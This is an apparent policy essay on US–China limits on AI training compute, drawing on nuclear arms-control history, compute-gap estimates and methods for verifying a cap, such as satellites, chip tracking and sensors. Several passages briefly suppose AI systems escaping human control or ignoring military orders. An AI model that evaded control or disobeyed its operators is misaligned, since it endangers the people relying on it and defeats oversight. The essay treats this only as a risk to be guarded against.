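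The ABM Treaty barely affected civilians. Its cap on radar power covered air traffic control in principle, but civilian airports had little use for radars that powerful. A cap on AI training would stop technology companies from improving their main product, so a defense ministry that opposed it would have rich allies. In 1969, by contrast, residents near the planned interceptor sites were among the opponents of the missile defense program.

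The military bargain would also be harder to reach, because even a somewhat better AI model is more useful to armed forces than a partial missile defense seemed in 1972. Generals would accept limits only if they expected a rival to cancel out any advantage quickly, as more warheads would have canceled out a missile shield, or if they feared the model itself.

If the United States and China agreed on a cap, it could still end as the ABM Treaty did, because of an outside threat. A third country that began training powerful models would give both of them a reason to leave, even if each had kept its promises to the other. Cheaper training would make this more likely, just as the spread of missile technology weakened a treaty written for two superpowers.

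## Must rivals be equal before they accept equal limits?

Rivals don't have to be equally strong before they accept the same limit. In most past agreements, though, the weaker side either had enough weapons to protect itself or had stopped expecting to catch up. China fits neither description clearly. Its best AI models are probably less than a year behind the American ones, but it has far less computing power, and its leaders still think they can close the gap.

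### The case that parity comes first

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, he argues that two countries have only ever reached agreements on strategic arms when they were already at parity, meaning roughly equal in overall strategic strength, or when one had decided that it could not win and had better accept a disadvantage. No country, he says, has ever signed away an overall lead in a vital technology, or accepted limits on developing one while it was behind but still hoped to win.

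Three of his examples, SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010), set identical ceilings for both sides. START allowed each country 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads.

SALT I (1972) is a less clear case because its limits on missile launchers were unequal. It froze launchers at existing levels, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. But it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the United States was well ahead on warheads, so McGuire counts the deal as preserving overall parity. Many American politicians were still uneasy about the lower number. Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union, which helps explain why the later ceilings were identical. An AI treaty that gave China a bigger allowance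 of anything would probably meet the same objection.

McGuire's main example of a lagging power making concessions is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States destroyed 846 and 283. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the Americans led. McGuire attributes this lopsided result to Mikhail Gorbachev's conclusion that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race.

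Another possible explanation is that Moscow thought it worth giving up two missiles for one to remove the American Pershing IIs from West Germany. The Pershings could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty mostly threatened Europe and Asia. President Reagan had offered to eliminate these missiles on both sides in 1981, before the United States had deployed its new ones, and Moscow refused. It agreed only after the Americans had missiles in place to trade. If this explanation is right, the treaty is evidence for bargaining from strength, but not necessarily for waiting until the rival gives up.

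### Which cases fit badly?

The Limited Test Ban of 1963 is a problem for the thesis because the United States then had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. McGuire includes the treaty because both countries had already conducted many tests and both accepted the same rule, but that is a much weaker condition than overall parity. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, point out that the superpowers agreed on some restraints while each was still doing all it could to get ahead. Although the Soviet Union was weaker, American intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

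McGuire himself gives a different account of 1963 in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He says nuclear talks produced nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the test ban and a crisis hotline followed within nine months. On this account, fear led to the agreements. If he is right, a shared scare over AI might produce an agreement between unequal powers.

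France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, as McGuire would expect of countries that are behind. France had tested its first bomb only three years earlier and China had not yet tested one, so both needed the atmospheric tests that the treaty banned. But both signed the comprehensive ban in 1996, although it preserved the American lead in testing. China had not conceded any nuclear race, but by then it could deter an attack, which seems to have been enough. McGuire's claim is about agreements between two countries, so it doesn't cover the 1996 ban, which has many members. Still, the ban is some of the best evidence of when China will accept a limit while it is behind.

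**The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922** also had more than two members. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and the American program would have produced the world's strongest battle fleet within a few years. The treaty fixed the tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total but settled for 60%, as American codebreakers knew it would from reading Tokyo's cables.

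Japan's decision fits the thesis fairly well. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not outbuild a much richer country and would ruin itself trying. But the three powers also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, which helped offset Japan's lower limit. The American fleet had two oceans to cover and would have had no strong base near Japan, so a Japanese fleet with 60% of its tonnage had a good chance in Japanese waters.

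The American decision is harder to reconcile with the thesis. Washington scrapped ships that would have put it ahead and accepted equality with Britain, though it could have afforded to outbuild everyone. McGuire could reply that the American lead did not exist yet, and that Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole program. Both points are true, but the country with the greatest potential still traded it for a fixed ratio, which is close to what a cap on AI training would require of the United States. The case weakens the thesis but does not quite refute it. It also shows the risk of unequal limits. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

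The failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946 fits the thesis, but it has other possible explanations. The United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed to share its nuclear secrets and hand over its bombs to an international authority, which would be the sole owner of atomic weapons. No country would be allowed to build its own. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had a bomb.

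The Soviet Union was behind but expected to catch up, and it refused to stop, as McGuire would predict. But it also disliked the terms. It would have had to admit inspectors and accept punishments it could not veto, while the Americans would have given up their bombs only at the end of the process and kept the knowledge of how to make them. Nobody can tell from this one refusal whether a fairer plan would have succeeded.

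Kissinger and Allison draw a broader lesson than McGuire does. They say no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. If they are right, even equal rivals would be less likely to accept a training cap. Their argument is weaker for a cap set above what both sides already have, since the superpowers did limit nuclear forces once each had plenty of them.

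The thesis is also weak because "overall strategic parity" can describe almost any deal. Strength includes missiles, warheads, technology and money, so after the signing an analyst can usually find something in which each side led. Nearly all the cases also involve the same two countries. The thesis's strongest claim is that a state that is behind, and lacks enough of a weapon to feel safe, rarely agrees to stop.

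### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China's best models six months to a year behind the best American ones. McGuire uses that range, while Dan Wang says six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

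Stanford University's 2026 AI Index appears to contradict this, finding that the gap has "effectively closed," according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The top American model led by only 2.7% in March, as Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) also reports. Such a small lead can still be consistent with a lag of months, because a difference of a few percent in test scores can take months to make up if scores are rising slowly. The lag in months is probably more useful to a military planner because it indicates how long one side would have a capability that the other lacked.

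The lag may also understate how far ahead the United States would be if neither country could copy the other. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, developers in both countries constantly take each other's algorithmic advances. McGuire adds that Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The estimated gap in new production is wider still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2% as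 much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. China has more computing power than its own production would suggest because its companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips.

China looks closer to the United States when measured by electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-center capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. But those totals include ordinary data centers, and Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

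In another Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power of a single Huawei campus, Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and from that the number of chips inside. They estimated that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centers in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

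Seven percent would still be enough for a very large training run. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their 16-chip clusters, 81,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A real run at Horinger would be slower, since the campus has other users and Huawei's chips may be harder to use together. Even so, China's chip shortage probably limits the size of its biggest run less than it limits how many experiments it can try and how many copies of a finished model it can operate. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore apply where the two countries are closest to equal.

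### Who gives up what under a cap?

An invented example shows how much depends on the level of the cap. Suppose the leader's largest training run so far took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the laggard's took 5×10²⁵, a sixth as much. Both may keep using the models they have. Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before, and both countries learn of them at the same time.

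| Rule | Leader's largest new run | Laggard's largest new run | Soonest the laggard can match the leader's present best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁵ | 1/30 of its record | 1/5 of its record | About 3 years |
| Cap of 10²⁶ | 1/3 of its record | Twice its record | 1 year |
| Cap of 10²⁷ | 3.3 times its record | 20 times its record | As soon as it has the chips |
| Freeze at present levels | Equal to its record | Equal to its record | About 20 months |

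A cap of 10²⁵ would give the leader's armed forces about three years of secure superiority, even though the leader must cut its largest run thirtyfold and the laggard only fivefold. The leader would keep the best model in the world, and nobody could train a better one under the cap until algorithms had improved thirtyfold. Scher and colleagues propose a lower cap of 10²⁴, which by the same reasoning would protect the lead for more than five years, and for longer if their ban on research into better algorithms worked. A treaty that banned possession of existing models above the cap, as Miotti's draft does, would eliminate the lead on the first day.

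The cap of 10²⁶ is the worst of these for the leader, which has to stop while the laggard doubles its largest run and matches the leader's present model within a year.

Neither country would have to give up anything immediately under a cap of 10²⁷. If both countries' training runs grew fourfold a year, the leader would reach the cap in about ten months and the laggard in about 26. The leader would then have to wait more than a year for its rival to catch up, and would be strongly tempted to leave the treaty. A high cap is easier to sign because it postpones the sacrifice, but it is useless if a model trained below it can already escape control. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also postpones the sacrifice. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

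A freeze that let each country repeat its largest training run but not exceed it would lengthen the laggard's delay, even though it looks neutral. Before the freeze, runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so progress is twelvefold a year and a sixfold gap takes about nine months to cross, which is close to estimates of China's actual lag. Once runs stop growing, only algorithms improve, and crossing the same gap takes about 20 months. A Chinese negotiator who did this arithmetic would conclude that the freeze would double China's lag and make it permanent.

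If McGuire's thesis is right, three of these four rules should fail. The 10²⁶ cap would remove the leader's advantage, while the 10²⁵ cap and the freeze would bind a laggard that has not conceded. The 10²⁷ cap has the best chance, but only until the leader reaches it.

However, equal models would not make the two countries equally strong. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models matched American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, in the economy and if necessary in the armed forces. If so, an American government could accept an equal training cap without giving up its overall advantage. That would remove one of McGuire's two obstacles but worsen the other, because Chinese generals would be asked to stop improving their models while facing about nine times as many American ones.

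SALT I suggests how unequal rivals could agree on limits, because it left each side with a lead in something. China has a large advantage in electricity. Wang says it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. But electricity is of little use for AI without chips, so a similar deal would probably have to give China more chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that officials already talk about exchanging "chips for safety." McGuire rejects the idea, pointing out that the superpowers never helped each other's nuclear weapons programs.

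### Why does second place matter so much in Beijing?

Chinese officials have historical reasons to distrust a limit proposed by a stronger country. In the 19th century, foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China. According to *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this history has made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or keep it in the second tier. Some Chinese commentators also suspect that requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain China's technology.

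Leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army also believe that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline, McGuire writes. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a similar view from Beijing. When a visiting columnist mentioned how long the superpowers had taken to build up nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese strategists thus want to avoid an outcome like the INF Treaty, which McGuire treats as a model of how a lagging power comes to accept a deal.

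Recent official contacts have not reassured either side. At the only round of AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. Before the talks resumed in 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

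Chinese experts could be sincerely worried about the danger and still reject a freeze. An author who toured AI institutes and technology companies in four Chinese cities was surprised that people raised AI safety unprompted, according to The Wire China. The experts distrust limits that preserve a gap, which is weaker evidence of how they would respond to limits that closed the gap.

### Widen the lead, threaten, or settle now?

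McGuire wants Washington to extend its AI lead over China before it negotiates. He thinks stricter export controls could increase that lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI and accept a deal that put even modest limits on it, and that they would keep the deal because the United States would use its better models to detect cheating. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also favors extending the lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

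It is uncertain whether controls could produce such a lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that in 2027 the United States would have six times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms, counting the chips those firms rent, and 12 times as much if controls were strictly enforced. The table shows the estimates for 2030.

| American capacity in 2030 as a multiple of China's | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
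|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 17 | 5 |

Stricter controls always leave China further behind than looser ones would. But if China's factories do well, strict controls leave it only as far behind as loose controls would if its factories did poorly. McGuire's plan requires Chinese leaders to conclude that they cannot catch up, and leaders who trusted their own chip industry would have no reason to think so. Rhodium expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict and loose controls, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. But the Commerce Department closed one large loophole days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. The loophole had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers.

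A wider gap could also be dangerous. China Books Review's *Before parity* warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to sabotage American projects. A two-year lead would also give the United States less reason to limit itself. McGuire expects the eventual deal to place only modest constraints on American AI, so his plan seems more likely to produce a treaty that restricts China than a cap that also binds the Pentagon.

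Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein begin from a similar premise, that China will not agree to stay second permanently, but they want a deal that slows both countries. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade if China refuses. McGuire, by contrast, would tighten controls whatever China did and keep those controls out of the talks. A threat works only if China believes the restrictions will follow a refusal and won't follow an agreement. Each restriction Washington imposes in advance leaves it with less to threaten, though it could still offer to lift one as a reward. Signing under such a threat would also remind Chinese officials of the unequal treaties, so the terms would have to be visibly equal.

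The remaining option is to settle while the gap is small. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Washington to raise a joint slowdown of frontier AI at the September talks, arguing that an agreement requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind China because its real advantage is in chips. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so it could match China's pace and spend the rest of its compute on safety and security.

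An early settlement seems the best match for a cap that binds both militaries. While the gap is small, the leader loses little under an equal limit and the laggard can hope to be level soon. But neither government is under much pressure to sign, because China still expects to catch up and American officials still expect to stay ahead. *Before parity* expects no credible talks on control until China has comparable capabilities, and suggests starting with a smaller agreement. Each country would promise that if one of its models leapt well beyond the state of the art, the other would get time to strengthen its defenses. This would not limit training, but it would get both militaries used to a rule that applied regardless of who was ahead.

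### What would weaker powers want?

Countries far behind the frontier could gain from a cap that held back the leaders. Russia may be as much as four years behind the United States and China, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026). Ukrainian drones have also damaged three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. A cap of 10²⁵ might stop Russia's rivals at once without affecting Russia for years.

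The nuclear record suggests that weaker powers would still want the right to catch up. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons even though the United States had promised to protect them. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty reserved nuclear weapons for five countries, and France stayed out until 1992. All three would probably object to a freeze at present levels because it would keep them permanently near the bottom. A single ceiling for everyone would be easier to defend in India or France, provided it left their laboratories room to grow.

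The United States and China would need these countries more under a low cap than under a high one. A state outside the treaty could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks with 1,600 H100s, which cost around $50 million at 2025 prices. India, France, Britain or Russia could easily afford that. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take 160,000 H100s, at a cost of about $5 billion. The United States has leverage over most of these countries because American firms design the leading AI chips and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It has much less leverage over Russia, which is already under American sanctions and could get chips from smugglers or China.

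## Can a military program be checked without exposing its secrets?

An inspection that proves a military is obeying a limit may also reveal that military's weaknesses to its rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. For AI, the trade-off looks manageable if the cap is near the scale of today's largest training runs, but severe if the cap is as low as 10²⁴ FLOP.

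In the model, one state might build weapons and another watches it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. First, the watching state must be likely enough to catch a violation that cheating isn't worth the risk. The likelihood required depends partly on how much both governments fear a catastrophe. Second, inspections must not teach the watching state so much that it would do better to attack, or to use what it learned in an arms race. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let in more inspectors. A deal becomes impossible when deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give.

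Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down.

Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons, but that office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons. They could easily make the same mistake about a defense ministry that kept inspectors out of its data centers, since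 it would have secrets to protect even if it had obeyed the training limits.

### Why are classified computing sites harder to inspect?

How severe the trade-off is depends largely on what other secrets an inspector might see. A commercial data center holds valuable secrets, such as customer data and the models it runs, but its location and approximate size are often public. A classified site may hold intercepted messages, war plans, cyberweapons and simulations of nuclear warheads, and even its existence may be secret.

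Governments have sometimes revealed sensitive locations to their rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of data centers could help a rival choose targets, but so could the list of nuclear bases.

The models themselves are harder to share because a rival could copy them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to give the agreement's technical body copies of it on request, including the finished version. The body would also give the United States and China information about declared runs. If an army had trained the model on classified reports, a rival with a copy might recover some of the reports' contents or learn how to fool the model.

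A military could avoid these terms by training no model with more than 10²² FLOP, but it would still have to show that it was not using its chips for larger training runs and had no hidden ones.

### How big would a secret training run be?

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.5×10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need roughly 29,000 chips to finish in that time. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, plus cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. The table gives the same calculation for other caps.

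| Run completed in 100 days | H100s needed | Power | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably, unless the owner hid it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Very unlikely |

The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU*, in which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask when enforcement of an AI agreement would break down. They think satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because at that size the cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

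The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Scher and colleagues expect agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

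Electricity records would help less under a lower cap, because more buildings would use enough power for a prohibited training run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as the smaller data centers.

Even a cap of 10²⁶ would be difficult to police with satellites alone. Scher and colleagues assume that training would use faster, less precise arithmetic, which would cut the chips needed for a run of that size to about 12,000, only just above what satellites can reliably find. If the owner tried to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape notice. A defense ministry would probably be better at hiding a site than a company, because it has closed bases and long practice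 at secrecy.

Another advantage of a high cap is that it needs less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman observe that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs change the balance less. A secret run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise give a state little advantage over what others could train legally. But such a cap may be too high to prevent a loss of control.

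Satellites and other national technical means reveal few extra secrets about the inspected military, since its rivals already use them. They are also the most mature method of verification. They can find a data center and roughly measure it, but they cannot show what its chips are doing.

### Could inspectors follow the chips?

Inspectors could avoid much of the search for hidden buildings by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because only a few companies make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But China also makes its own AI chips, so it would have to open its factories to inspectors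 too.

Tracking chips would reveal how many a military had and where it kept them. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a register of the location, type and quantity of chips in every large cluster, updated at least every 90 days, and two weeks' notice before any chips move. A rival could use this to estimate how much AI an army could run in wartime, and would see any expansion coming. That would be uncomfortable, but it would not reveal what the models could do. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear forces came with a similar exchange. Washington and Moscow gave each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons.

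The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a million would be enough for more than thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. If a treaty tracked all new chips, inspectors would mainly have to solve this problem once, when the treaty took effect. The problem would matter less as the old chips wore out.

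Counting chips at declared sites is simple enough to begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. At a classified site, inspectors would also see the building's layout and some of its security, and might recognize equipment that hinted at the site's purpose. Chips that reported their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but today's chips aren't secure enough to stop a determined government from faking the reports.

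### How could inspectors tell what the chips are doing?

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself. Negotiators might therefore be able to leave out the layers that reveal too much about a military site and rely more on the others. Baker and colleagues don't design a separate system for classified sites, so what each layer would expose there is a matter of judgment.

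**Security features inside the chips** could expose the least if they worked. A chip would keep a signed record of its work, test the record against the treaty's rules and release only a pass or a fail. But the record would contain what a spy would want, and individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features in leading companies' chips. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. Four million H100s would cost $120 billion, based on figures from Baker and colleagues.

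**Network taps**, which read data passing between chips, would be easier to add to existing machines, though the most thorough versions need redesigned hardware. They may be the hardest method for a military to accept, because they would put a device approved by a rival inside a classified network. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, scan every device and take a random sample apart. These precautions would reduce the risk of a hidden transmitter, but a defense ministry might still worry that its experts had missed something.

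**Power and temperature sensors** would reveal less because they would not read any data, though they could show when a site was unusually busy, which might alert a rival to a coming operation. Inspectors would compare the measurements with the work the owner had declared, and rerun small samples of that work to check the declaration. They would need to do this on a computer both countries trusted. The inspecting country would supply and guard the machine, while the host would control what information left the room. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared facility "a tall order," and a ministry would be especially reluctant to load a warhead simulation onto a rival's computer.

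Sensors also have a margin of error, which matters more under a low cap. Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for months. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 29% of the chips, but a 10²⁴ FLOP run of the same length would use only 0.3%. Measurements accurate to 1% would easily detect the larger run but could miss the smaller one.

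A simpler method, which may suit classified sites best, is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished language model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could still run models efficiently but would be poor at training large ones. Inspectors would need to examine and keep monitoring the cables but wouldn't have to read any code or data.

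This would work much better for a high cap. At the speed assumed in the table, one group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴. A treaty with the lower cap would need either closer checks on what each group was doing or much smaller groups, which might be too small to run the largest models well.

Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the technical methods need years of research, though they think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, treaty members would have to rely on more visits by inspectors, the kind of access militaries like least.

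### Would people inside a secret program talk?

Interviews and whistleblower programs are much closer to ready because they need little new technology. They work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to an early version of Gemini. Future projects may need fewer people because AI now does much of the work of building AI, and a smaller staff can keep a secret more easily.

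A classified program would also choose its staff for loyalty and punish them for talking. Baker and colleagues want employees to have regular private contact with inspectors, who would ask only narrow questions agreed in advance. For example, an inspector could ask whether an employee had worked on a training run larger than the owner declared, and an answer of "no" would reveal little. But a government would have to let people who know its most valuable secrets meet a rival's officials, some of whom might try to recruit them as spies. Staff in an authoritarian country might also doubt any promise of protection.

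Intelligence agencies can look for informants without the other government's consent, but their success depends partly on luck. Inspectors learned of important parts of Iraq's weapons programs only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Governments could not count on a similar defection from China or the United States to enforce a treaty, though the possibility of one might discourage some officials from cheating.

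### What did nuclear inspectors get to see?

Nuclear inspectors usually saw particular items under rules negotiated in advance. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because they realized that Soviet inspectors could study American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

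The INF Treaty of 1987 used a narrower approach. The United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure.

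Soviet leaders had to overrule their armed forces to accept inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders concluded that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would not help the Americans in a war. American officials accepted narrower inspections, knowing they would miss some violations, because they would still catch enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

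The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a similar compromise. Inspectors had extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Making the material for a bomb takes large, distinctive plants, so inspectors could learn a great deal without entering the bases. AI training is harder to inspect separately from secret work, because a military could use the same building and the same chips for both.

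Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system is dangerous. A compute cap avoids that problem because inspectors wouldn't have to judge the model. But unlike a banned missile, a chip can switch from running a model to training one in minutes, so inspectors would need to monitor chips permanently.

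A neutral inspectorate could remove the trade-off only if both rivals trusted it to see everything and report nothing except whether a state had complied. The CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, and a Chinese general would probably remember that if an international body asked to enter a military data center.

### Should inspectors monitor only military AI?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, propose research into monitoring only the computing power used for military AI. Participating countries would track it with tamper-resistant equipment, and civilian developers would avoid the costs and loss of privacy that come with monitoring. The proposal depends on the untested hypothesis that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally. That hypothesis seems doubtful for autonomous weapons, since the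 software that guides a drone can be quite small.

The larger problem is that monitoring only military sites would send inspectors to the places with the most secrets and leave commercial laboratories free to train models of any size. The Pentagon already gets its best models from companies, so it could keep improving its AI without breaking a limit on its own training. A rival that accepted the same monitoring would have exposed its military data centers for very little protection.

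Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that transparency conflicts with security, and say that getting the leading powers to open up their military AI currently looks like "an insurmountable hurdle." They argue that this difficulty makes the risks more urgent. That urgency is a good reason to develop inspection methods that reveal less, but it doesn't give a defense ministry any reason to allow inspections before those methods exist.

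## Does the military need for controllable AI give rivals a reason to limit training?

Armed forces have their own reason to be wary of very capable AI, since a weapon that ignores orders endangers the side that uses it. American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed human control of AI. So far this shared interest has produced only understandings about how armed forces use AI, not limits on training. This interest would support a training limit only if officials also thought training a very capable model was dangerous in itself, or the model had almost no chance of becoming controllable.

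### Why do commanders want AI they can control?

If an AI system attacks a target nobody ordered it to attack, the commander loses control of part of the force but is still responsible for the result. Commanders also need to know how a weapon will fail. If a missile misses one time in ten, they can fire two. They can't plan around a system whose mistakes nobody can predict, especially if thousands of copies might make the same mistake at once.

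The first victims of a malfunctioning weapon are likely to include friendly forces. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

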